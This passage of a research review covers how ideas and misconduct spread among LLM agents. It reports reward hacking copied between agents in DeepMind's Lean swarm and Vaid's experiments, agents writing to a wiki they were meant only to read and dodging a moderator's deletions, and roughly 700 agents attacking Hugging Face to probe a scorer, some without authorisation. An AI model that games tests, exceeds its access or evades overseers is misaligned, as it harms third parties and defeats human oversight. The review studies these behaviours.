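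The figures for Llama 3 may be low partly because its agents remembered three interactions instead of five. If a quarter of an agent's possible partners are committed, the chance that its last three partners were all committed is 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for its last five. An agent with a shorter memory is therefore more likely to lose all record of the old convention.

On an open network, one owner could create a committed minority by running several agents with the same instruction. The thresholds don't apply directly there, though, because agents don't usually earn points for matching a random partner, and they can ignore or leave a group whose conventions they don't share.

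### From a joke religion to a crypto token

The best-known public case of agents recombining ideas began in March 2024, when Andy Ayrey, an artist and developer from New Zealand, set up Infinite Backrooms, a website that published long conversations between two copies of Claude 3 Opus. The copies talked through a simulated command line, and no person took part once a conversation had started. In one exchange, they turned an obscene image from the early internet into a mock religion, the "Goatse of Gnosis". Ayrey then wrote a paper about it with Claude as co-author.

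Next, Ayrey trained another model, based on Meta's Llama, on text that included his own conversations with Claude. In June 2024 it began posting on X as Truth Terminal, a crude and funny persona that kept returning to the religion and said it wanted money. Replies from people gave it new material. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

In October 2024, an anonymous person created a crypto token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, and brought it to Truth Terminal's attention. The account endorsed it, and by the end of the month the token was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The token's owners then had a financial reason to spread the religion, which brought the account more followers and replies.

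The Claude conversations combined an old meme with religious language, Ayrey's training gave the result a lasting persona, and the token gave it a price. Najarro and colleagues suggest that in open settings, the survival of a creation can depend on markets, users and other agents rather than on a goal the designer set in advance. That seems to have happened here.

But people were involved throughout. Ayrey chose the training text and, at least in the early months, reviewed posts before they went out. Strangers decided which posts to share, and one of them made the token. The case shows that an idea from a conversation between models can have large effects outside it, but not that this would have happened without people. It is also a single case, and most other conversations on Infinite Backrooms led to nothing comparable. Crustafarianism, Moltbook's religion, also appeared alongside a token,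 so models' tendency to produce religious parody is probably not the only reason such stories spread.

### Artefacts that outlast their makers

If agents can go back to the original version of an idea, they don't have to rely on a chain of retellings. In TerraLingua, the simulated world mentioned earlier, the texts agents write remain after they die, and later agents can read them, reuse them or build on them. Its developers found branching families of texts, in which several later texts descended from the same earlier one.

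A lasting record can limit drift if agents consult it. Suppose each retelling has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, like each summary in the earlier example. The detail then has about a 35% chance of surviving ten retellings. If the tenth agent reads the original instead, the chance is 90%.

Records also make it easier to combine ideas, because an agent can draw on two works whose makers never met. But a family tree of artefacts doesn't show that later works are better or more original, since an agent that copies an old text and changes its title also adds a branch.

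### When do agents become more alike?

A simple model shows how the opposing pulls can balance. Let $x_t$ be some property of an agent's writing at step $t$, and $l$ the attractor's position. At each step, the agent keeps a share $s$ of its distance from the attractor, with $s$ between 0 and 1, and outside input adds a random amount $\varepsilon_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x_{t+1} = l + s(x_t - l) + \varepsilon_t$$

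If different agents receive independent input, the standard deviation among them settles at

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}$$

With $s = 0.5$, this is about $1.15\sigma$, so the agents stay varied as long as new input arrives. Without input, their differences shrink to 0.1% of their original size within ten steps. Input that reaches every agent at once adds no variety among them.

Shared training strongly pushes models towards similar views, even when they come from different companies. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models from six labs a survey about human nature, knowledge and reality, and the models agreed on about half of its 119 positions. Short personas changed some of those answers, but telling a model it was a philosopher had no effect on a separate measure of whether it described the world as good, safe, enticing or alive. A full persona file might have more effect, since agents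 on Moltbook resemble their owners in many small ways.

Agents' ideas have converged most clearly when copies of one model talk without a task, when instructions let them write what they like, and when they benefit from matching one another. Occasional outside input didn't prevent convergence in the 200-round conversations described earlier, which returned to familiar content after each interruption.

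Variety has lasted longer when agents have had a specific task. In Anthropic's tests where Claude Opus 4 had a particular task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the spiritual attractor within 50 turns. Rephrasing preserved the tone of a text better than freer tasks did, and different models kept much of their own character in debate. On Moltbook, some communities became more uniform and others less so, while the communities' vocabularies grew further apart. A platform can therefore become more varied overall while agents within some of its communities become more alike.

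Memory can make agents more alike or more different. In the naming game it produced agreement, because every agent remembered choices from the same small group. On an open network, agents remember different owners, tasks and conversations, which should keep them different. None of these experiments varied memory, personas and outside input one at a time, so it isn't clear how much variety each adds.

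## How does misconduct spread from one agent to many?

Agents can spread ways of breaking rules through the same routes as any other idea. Researchers have mostly studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. If many agents cheat at about the same time, the cause could be contagion, in which a behaviour passes from one agent to others that see it or its results. But agents running on the same model might also find the same flaw independently.

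### A swarm of mathematicians

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each had its own mathematical persona. The conjectures were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every submission the grader accepted. Their instructions prohibited cheating on penalty of zero credit, but only the grader enforced this.

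The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta discovered that it could change what the symbols in a conjecture meant, so that the grader accepted a proof of something trivially true. Its false proofs went into the library, where agents looking for good techniques worked out the trick and saved it in their own files. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

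Clark, in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, gives the roles that the researchers identified:

| Role | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it. But the other 14, including five that had initially held back, could finish the problems quickly because a false proof took much less work than a real one.

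The rules of the contest also encouraged honest agents to start cheating. Each problem closed for good once any agent's proof passed, so every false proof that passed left fewer problems for the honest agents. One agent saw cheaters go unpunished and reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

Some agents objected to the cheating. Prover-beta audited the library, warned three other agents and stopped work in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in a private test, reported it and posted a public warning. Others asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. But nobody read the complaints until the run was over, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. Most of the swarm didn't learn of the flaw before the problems ran out.

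The Next Web reports that cheating also appeared in other, independent runs, but gives only one set of shares. The swarm had no comparison group without a library, so it isn't clear how many of the 14 would have found the flaw on their own.

### Planting a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that controlled what agents saw. All were preregistered, meaning that Vaid wrote down the design and predictions before collecting the data. The experiments covered six models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. About 80% of these ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the results are about that model.

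Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having its code return the wrong answer. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

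Vaid planted each cheat by taking code from an agent that had cheated in an earlier experiment and putting it in a record of teammates' work, usually labelled "accepted". Vaid then changed one feature at a time, such as the label or the number of cheats.

The most widely quoted result appears to come from teams of 4 or 16 agents with no planted cheat, where each agent could read its teammates' submissions from the previous round. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. If some problems are more tempting than others, agents working on them are more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat without having seen one.

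The experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because agents learned from one sentence in the instructions that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that received this sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that received an empty record without the sentence, only 4 cheated. A hint that cheating would work was therefore enough for many agents to cheat, even without a bad example.

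Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid tested only one Claude model, so this doesn't show that Claude models in general resist bad examples. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Rejections and warnings

When agents see an accepted cheat, they learn from its acceptance that the system tolerates cheating, and from its code how to cheat. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats (34%) also cheated.

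Fewer agents copy a cheat once it has been rejected, but its code still shows them a way to pass the faulty test. Seeing honest work fail can also lead agents to cheat. When the record showed six honest teammates failing the test and contained no cheats, 14% of agents cheated. Removing rejected cheats from the record might work better than labelling them, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

Warnings helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed that the system had accepted it. More warnings also helped. In a test with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

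The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm objected after the grader had accepted the false proofs, which may help explain why they had so little effect.

### Carry-over to new tasks

Vaid also gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

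The test with notes is closer to how agents work on a social platform. It suggests that a habit of cheating would mostly fade between sessions unless an agent wrote down that the method was worth reusing. Prover-theta did this when it recorded the flaw in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

### Cheating in a network

How far a cheat spreads depends on how many agents see it and how many of those copy it. If each cheater has $k$ neighbours, and each neighbour copies with probability $p$, one cheater leads on average to

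$$R = kp$$

new cheaters. With six neighbours, cheating grows at first only if $p$ is above one in six, or about 17%. If 10% copy, $R$ is 0.6, and a single cheat leads to about 1.5 others in total before it dies out. If 30% copy, $R$ is 1.8, and the fourth round of copying alone adds about ten cheaters. Growth slows later because the cheaters' neighbours start to overlap.

Vaid tested this with 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Those 64 never copied, so on average only about 4.5 of a cheater's six neighbours could copy the cheat, which raises the threshold to about 22%.

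The actual rate of copying was well above that. Of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none. Some had several cheating neighbours, so the rate after seeing a single cheat may be lower. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share at that later point was 12%.

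The planted cheat can't account for most of the early cheating, though. At first only its six neighbours could see it, and they made up about 3% of the 191 agents in each network whose behaviour Vaid hadn't fixed. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Those agents then became examples for others.

The result also depended on which of two problems a network worked on. The published counts are consistent with eight networks working on the first problem and four on the second. All 3,055 agents on the second problem followed the rule. A forecaster who had seen only the first problem would have expected an outbreak on the second.

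### Conformity without cheating

A group of agents can also get stuck in a position that its members wouldn't normally choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly in groups of 50 agents running on the same model. At each step, the software picked an agent at random, told it what the others currently supported, and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

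Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. The probability that the next agent chooses A is close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m + h)]\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures the model's own leaning towards A. If $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time. But if 95% of the group supports B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time, so the majority for B persists. With a stronger leaning, $h = 0.5$, an agent in that same group would choose A 17% of the time, and the group would gradually return to A.

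In tests, whether a starting majority lasted depended on the topic. When groups running Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, they came to favour self-identification. When about 90% of members started in favour of biological sex classification, virtually all of them stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always returned to renewable energy. A majority against the opinion a group would otherwise favour could persist in more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues also use the formula to forecast how many hostile members it would take to change a group's majority opinion.

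They call such a lasting majority "collective misalignment", meaning that the group contradicts its usual leaning, whether or not its opinion is harmful. The agents gave no reasons and had nothing to gain from either opinion, so the study doesn't show that dishonesty spreads this way. These groups also needed a large opposing majority at the start, whereas one accepted cheat swayed most of the agents that ran on OpenAI's models in Vaid's experiments. A likely reason is that a cheat solves an agent's problem, while agreeing with the majority about energy doesn't.

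### The German wiki

Two incidents in 2026 involved OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately. In one, the source of the "R4" and "#4" labels discussed earlier, agents taking a web research test began writing to DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German-speaking software developers, although OpenAI had meant them only to read the internet.

Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned up. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. Three days into that week, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

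SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports a total of roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Clark gives 18,000. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) analyses 14,591 revisions from an archive that is missing some edits.

The agents exchanged answers, pooled results and, according to Fortune (2026), shared tips on cheating in the evaluation. They also settled on common formats for their posts within a day. Agents with the same questions had started up to 16 hours apart, so some could find answers to questions they hadn't reached yet. But Lütje found no robust link between coordination and recorded progress in 510 groups of agents. Few groups demonstrably received an answer in advance, so Lütje may have missed a real benefit.

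The wiki's operator has since published a log of which pages agents requested. Lütje used it to study newcomers whose first written page lacked a marker that other agents were using to coordinate. Of the newcomers that later used the marker, 40.2% had earlier requested other pages that carried it, compared with 31.7% of those that didn't later use it. Lütje first took this as evidence that the marker spread from agent to agent, then withdrew the claim, partly because agents chose which pages to request.

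OpenAI classed the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning its system had failed to follow human intentions. It also said there was no clear standard for reporting such cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers later found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages and shared data.

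### The improvised message board

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the more serious incident to a note as well. On 12 May, an agent in training used an internal system to ask whether others had found a missing file, and more agents began leaving messages there. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July didn't know about this message board. Engineers rebuilt the system that month after heavy use had crashed it, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages.

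OpenAI then restarted a cybersecurity evaluation, and on 8 July an agent left a request for help that started a new board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what followed. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model.

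The agents were mostly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Many already had the answers they needed but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Agents had got the idea from a published paper about the evaluation, and newcomers picked it up from the board.

Working habits also spread on the board, such as using the words HOLD and VETO to manage shared projects. METR's account of personal mailboxes shows how copying and separate invention can look alike. An agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently. Later that day, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox, and its written reasoning shows that it deliberately copied the format. Without that reasoning, an outsider could easily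 have concluded that all the mailboxes traced back to the first.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Even the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. In DeepMind's swarm, nearly a quarter of the agents had objected. Those agents had a feedback channel for complaints, whereas some agents on OpenAI's board reasoned that they had no way to report what they saw. That may explain part of the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

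### Were the agents persuaded or already inclined?

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation) argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, although these made up only 22% of the evaluation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small and unusual group.

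METR also used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 attackers gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and most had more than one reason:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
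| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't check these classifications in detail. Taken at face value, they suggest that most agents joined because the attack might help with their own task, rather than because another agent had told them to.

There is also evidence that agents influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Until then, they had been looking for ways to cheat but had not attacked Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Another stopped because it lacked authorisation, then went ahead after a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. However, a breakthrough posted on the board had just made the attack more promising, so some agents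 may have responded to the opportunity rather than to their peers' approval.

OpenAI suspects that training contributed. It had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and believes their habit of communicating carried over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. The agents may therefore have started out inclined both to cheat when stuck and to accept work from other agents.

Vaid's experiments allow a rough estimate of how much cheating would have happened anyway. Among Luna agents, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. If seeing a cheat never discourages cheating, nearly half of the Luna agents that cheated after seeing one would have done so regardless. For GPT-4.1, the share is about a tenth. The proportion of cheating that results from seeing another agent cheat can therefore differ greatly between models, and nobody has measured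 it for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR couldn't run tests on that model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers.

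## How well can a closed group of agents be predicted?

Researchers who control every agent in a group can start the same group again and see what recurs. They can also measure how agents respond to one another and use this to forecast the group's behaviour. Both approaches have had some success, mostly in predicting averages over short periods.

### The same world, ten times

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents in a simulated world with a public feed, private messages and shared workspaces. Each agent had a fixed persona and kept its own memory, but none had a task. Agents woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity, and chose whom to contact and what to write. The researchers ran this world ten times on the model Qwen3.5-122B, starting each run with the same personas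 and empty memories, and compared the runs over 65 hours. Only random sampling and its effects on timing could make the runs differ.

In every run, agents contacted many others at first and then dropped most of them. Alisch and colleagues called a pair "sustained" once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row, and reading the other agent's posts counted as contact. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs per run became sustained.

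The overall shape of the network was much the same each time. Of 37 measures, such as the network's density and the rate at which pairs fell silent, 32 met the researchers' criterion for stability. If a measure has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the ten worlds, the criterion is

$$\frac{\sigma}{|\mu|} < 0.71$$

The test for stability is lenient, since a measure that averaged 10 could have a standard deviation of 7 and still pass. Most measures varied much less than that, and the median ratio of standard deviation to mean was 0.17. The five that failed all described whether similar agents tended to connect. Their averages were close to zero, so even small differences between runs were large in proportion.

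It is much harder to predict which pairs will form. Twenty-three pairs became sustained in four or more worlds, about twice the 12.2 expected if agents differed only in how many partners they kept, so some agents seem to suit each other. But 544 pairs became sustained at least once, and 370 of them did so in only one world.

Based on the published counts, a pair that formed in one world had about an 11% chance of forming in each of the others. The chance for a random pair was 6.6%, and it would be about 9.4% if the only thing that carried over between worlds were how sociable each agent was. Watching one world therefore helps little in predicting who will pair up in another, even though the excess of recurring pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

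The pairing result also held only in the main configuration. When Alisch and colleagues ran the same personas ten times on Llama 4 Scout, no pair recurred in four or more worlds, although sociability alone would have produced about two such pairs. Three other sets of personas showed no excess of recurring pairs either, but each had only five runs, too few to detect the effect even in the main configuration.

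The first two hours of contact gave some indication of which pairs would last. The researchers scored the emotions and traits that agents expressed in their messages, then fitted a forecasting model to nine worlds and tested it on the tenth. Given one pair that lasted and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 55% for a model based on how similar the two personas were and 50% for guessing. The best simple model, based mainly on how much the pair talked in those first hours, reached 75%, and adding the emotions and traits barely improved it.

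### Swapping personas and memories

Alisch and colleagues saved each agent's complete state at intervals and tested copies outside the world, so the tests couldn't affect the run. Saving the states also let them swap parts between two agents. In a separate world they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, and later swapped its persona or memory with those of 20 ordinary agents. They then calculated how far each combination was from the average ordinary agent on 105 measures of behaviour, using a scale on which 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

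| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Either memory or persona alone moved an ordinary agent about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian one, and memory had a slightly larger effect. All 20 swaps used the same authoritarian agent, so the relative effects might differ with a less extreme persona or a shorter memory.

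The researchers also swapped the memory and conversation history of two agents in a running world. One of them, Leonard, had been in regular contact with an agent called Mary. When the world continued without the swap, Mary sent Leonard's account 574 messages in 24 hours. After the swap, she sent it none and sent 30 to the account that now held Leonard's memory. This is only one swap, but it suggests that Mary's relationship was with whichever account behaved as Leonard had.

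Because memories build up during a run, measurements taken on the first day may become less useful for forecasting later behaviour.

### A rule borrowed from magnets

The researchers in the ten-world experiment mainly looked at what recurred. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each agent's next opinion and, from there, the course of a whole discussion. Their groups had 32 agents, each with its own persona or area of expertise. Over eight rounds, they discussed either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement they could accept or reject.

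A fixed network determined who could exchange messages, and each link was either friendly or unfriendly. In every round, each agent read its neighbours' latest messages in two inboxes, one for each kind of link. It then gave its opinion and wrote a short message with one reason. It did not see earlier rounds.

El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours. Let $s_j(t)$ be $+1$ if agent $j$ holds one opinion in round $t$ and $-1$ if it holds the other. Let $J_{ij}$ be $+1$ for a friendly link, $-1$ for an unfriendly one and 0 if there is no link. The chance that agent $i$ holds opinion $+1$ in the next round is then

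$$P(s_i(t+1) = +1) = \sigma\Big(g_i + \beta \sum_j J_{ij}\, s_j(t)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from its persona and the question, and $\beta$ is the weight the agent gives its neighbours. Suppose an agent leans slightly against a statement, with $g_i = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$. If three friendly neighbours support the statement and one opposes it, the sum is 2 and the agent supports it with a probability of 67%. If an unfriendly neighbour also opposes it, the sum rises to 3 and the probability to 79%, because an unfriendly neighbour's view pushes the agent the other way.

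This version often did little better than guessing, because it assumes that an unfriendly neighbour repels exactly as strongly as a friendly one attracts. In most cases, the agents were instead drawn slightly towards the opinions of unfriendly neighbours, though much less than towards those of friendly ones. El and colleagues therefore gave the two kinds of link separate weights, and fitted these to one set of questions before testing the rule on others.

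The main score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to agents that changed their opinion and agents that kept it, and to both opinions. A rule that always predicted no change would score 50%, because it would be right only about the agents that kept their opinion. Across four models and both types of question, the improved rule scored 75% to 86% when it predicted one round ahead. It scored 61% to 77% when it received only the opinions from before the discussion and had to generate all eight rounds itself.

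The method beat every simpler one, though sometimes only narrowly. For Gemma agents discussing new maths problems, it scored 68.4% over whole runs, while a rule that ignored the network and used only the group's average opinion scored 68.3%. When predicting one round ahead, they scored 80.8% and 72.7% respectively. Knowing each agent's neighbours therefore helped much more with predicting the next round than the whole discussion.

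The rule also worked on some groups unlike the original ones. It was fitted to GPT-4o mini agents in random networks and then tested on networks with new shapes, where it scored 85% to 98% one round ahead and 60% to 89% over whole runs. It scored about 80% to 82% one round ahead on questions it had not been fitted to in a mixed group of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

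### Forecasting the mix of outcomes

El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. One might reach a clear majority while another stayed split. Even the best forecast based only on those shared conditions would therefore get some runs wrong.

A simplified version of the rule suggests why. Suppose every agent has $n$ friendly neighbours, no unfriendly ones and no leaning of its own. If the average opinion is $x$, on a scale from $-1$ to $+1$, then the next average is approximately

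$$x_{\text{next}} = \tanh\left(\frac{\beta n x}{2}\right)$$

A lead of 0.1 grows to 0.20, then 0.38, then 0.64 if $\beta n$ is 4, but shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.025 if $\beta n$ is 1. On average, the groups that El and colleagues studied were in the range where leads grow. This explains why agents that began undecided usually became more certain. It also means that a few random choices can determine which side wins when a group starts close to evenly divided.

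The researchers therefore sorted discussions into five types by outcome, such as a lasting split or a majority that switched sides, and tested whether the rule could predict how often each type occurred. The predicted shares were off by about three percentage points on average for maths problems and five for political statements. The rule overestimated how often individual agents went back and forth, but these errors largely cancelled out across the group.

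Some tendencies were specific to a model. On statements that the researchers had labelled politically left or right, 75% of Gemma groups leaned right before any discussion, and 96% did after eight rounds. The share rose from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o mini groups and hardly changed for Llama groups. A forecaster who knew a model's usual drift could predict the average direction for its groups, but not necessarily the result of a single discussion.

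### Two in ten is not twenty in a hundred

El and colleagues fitted their rule to records of group discussions. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* instead describes a forecast built entirely from individual agents' answers. The forecast covers a cascade in which agents decide whether to share a post after learning how many of the accounts they follow have shared it.

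The researchers measured $f(m,k)$, the probability that an agent shares a post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have done so. They tested four political posts on the small model Mistral 7B, querying it 200 times for each combination of post, $m$ and $k$. With $k$ up to 155, this took about two million queries per post.

An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on how many contacts it had as well as on the fraction $m/k$ of them that had shared it, whereas many theories of how behaviour spreads assume that only the fraction matters. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. With 20 contacts, sharing became more likely than not once about 30% of them had shared, but with 152 contacts the threshold was around 10%.

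To get from one decision to a cascade, the researchers first allowed for repeated chances. An agent that declines is asked again whenever another contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have done so is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{r=1}^{m} \big(1 - f(r,k)\big)$$

If the chance is 10% after the first contact shares and 30% after the second, then $F$ is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7$, or 37%.

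The researchers then used mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular neighbours by their average effect. Suppose every agent has $k$ contacts and a fraction $\rho_0$ of agents share the post at the start. Let $q$ be the probability that a given contact ends up sharing. Leaving out the agent that the contact might influence, the contact has $k-1$ other contacts of its own, so

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m} q^m (1-q)^{k-1-m} F(m,k)$$

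The unknown $q$ appears on both sides of the equation because each agent's choice depends on the others'. One can solve for it by starting with $q = 0$, calculating the right-hand side, putting the result back in and repeating until $q$ stops changing. Suppose $k$ is 3, a tenth of agents share at the start, and $F$ is 20% after one contact has shared and 90% after two. The first step gives a $q$ of 10%, the next gives 14%, and the calculation settles at about 18%. When agents have different numbers of contacts, the full equation averages over those numbers.

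The forecasts closely matched full simulations in which a language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. They also predicted tipping points, where a few more initial sharers turn a small cascade into one that reaches most of the network. The main exception was a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly sooner than forecast.

Forecasts based on the fraction alone did much worse. In networks where a few agents had very many contacts, they predicted a large cascade from almost any number of initial sharers, whereas the full measurements put the tipping point between 4% and 13% of agents, depending on the post. For a post about gun rights in a sparse network, the fraction-only forecast made the opposite error, missing a cascade that reached most agents. Because the errors go in both directions, a fixed correction can't remove them.

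The full forecast succeeded partly because of how the experiment was designed. The agents had only a minimal persona and no memory, and they saw nothing except the post and the two numbers. Once the researchers had measured the response to those numbers, little else could make the forecast wrong. If agents remembered earlier decisions, their repeated decisions would no longer be independent and the formula for $F$ would not hold. The experiment shows how to turn accurate measurements of agents into a forecast, but not whether anyone could measure agents with long memories accurately enough.

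### Good guesses about agents, wrong guesses about the group

The rule of El and colleagues is an example of a surrogate model, a statistical stand-in for language-model agents. A surrogate can generate thousands of simulated discussions with little computation, but it uses its own output from each round as input to the next, so any error carries forward.

In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tested how this affects forecasts by reanalysing 9,455 of the discussions published by El and colleagues, using surrogates given different information. Neighbours' opinions improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. On new questions, they also improved forecasts of the group's average opinion, but by only about 1.6 percentage points in the share of agents holding each view. When the networks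 were new as well, the gain was uncertain, but it became clearer once the surrogates also received information about personas and questions.

The main exception is Llama agents discussing political statements in new networks. Log loss in the table measures errors in predicting individual agents and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Information the surrogate used | Log loss per decision | Average error in the group's split |
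|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 9 percentage points |
| Also the group's average | 0.183 | 21 percentage points |
| Also its neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 27 percentage points |

Each addition made the surrogate better at predicting individual agents but worse at predicting the group. Itkin chose this case because it shows the reversal clearly, but it isn't typical. In 14 of the 16 combinations, adding neighbours' opinions also reduced the estimated group error.

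The reversal is possible because individual errors cancel out for some surrogates but not for others. Suppose every agent has a 50% chance of agreeing with a statement. One surrogate estimates 60% for half of the agents and 40% for the rest, while another estimates 55% for everyone. The second is closer for each agent, but its forecast for the group is five percentage points too high, while the first gets the group exactly right. When the second surrogate simulates the next round, its extra supporters also influence their neighbours, which can increase the error.

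After finalizing the surrogates and the main comparisons, Itkin ran 192 new discussions of 24 statements. In his earlier tests, adding past opinions had made forecasts worse for groups of Gemma agents and better for groups of Qwen agents. The new data confirmed neither effect for forecasts made from the start of a discussion. When the surrogates were first given three real rounds, adding past opinions reduced the mean squared error for Qwen groups by about 12%.

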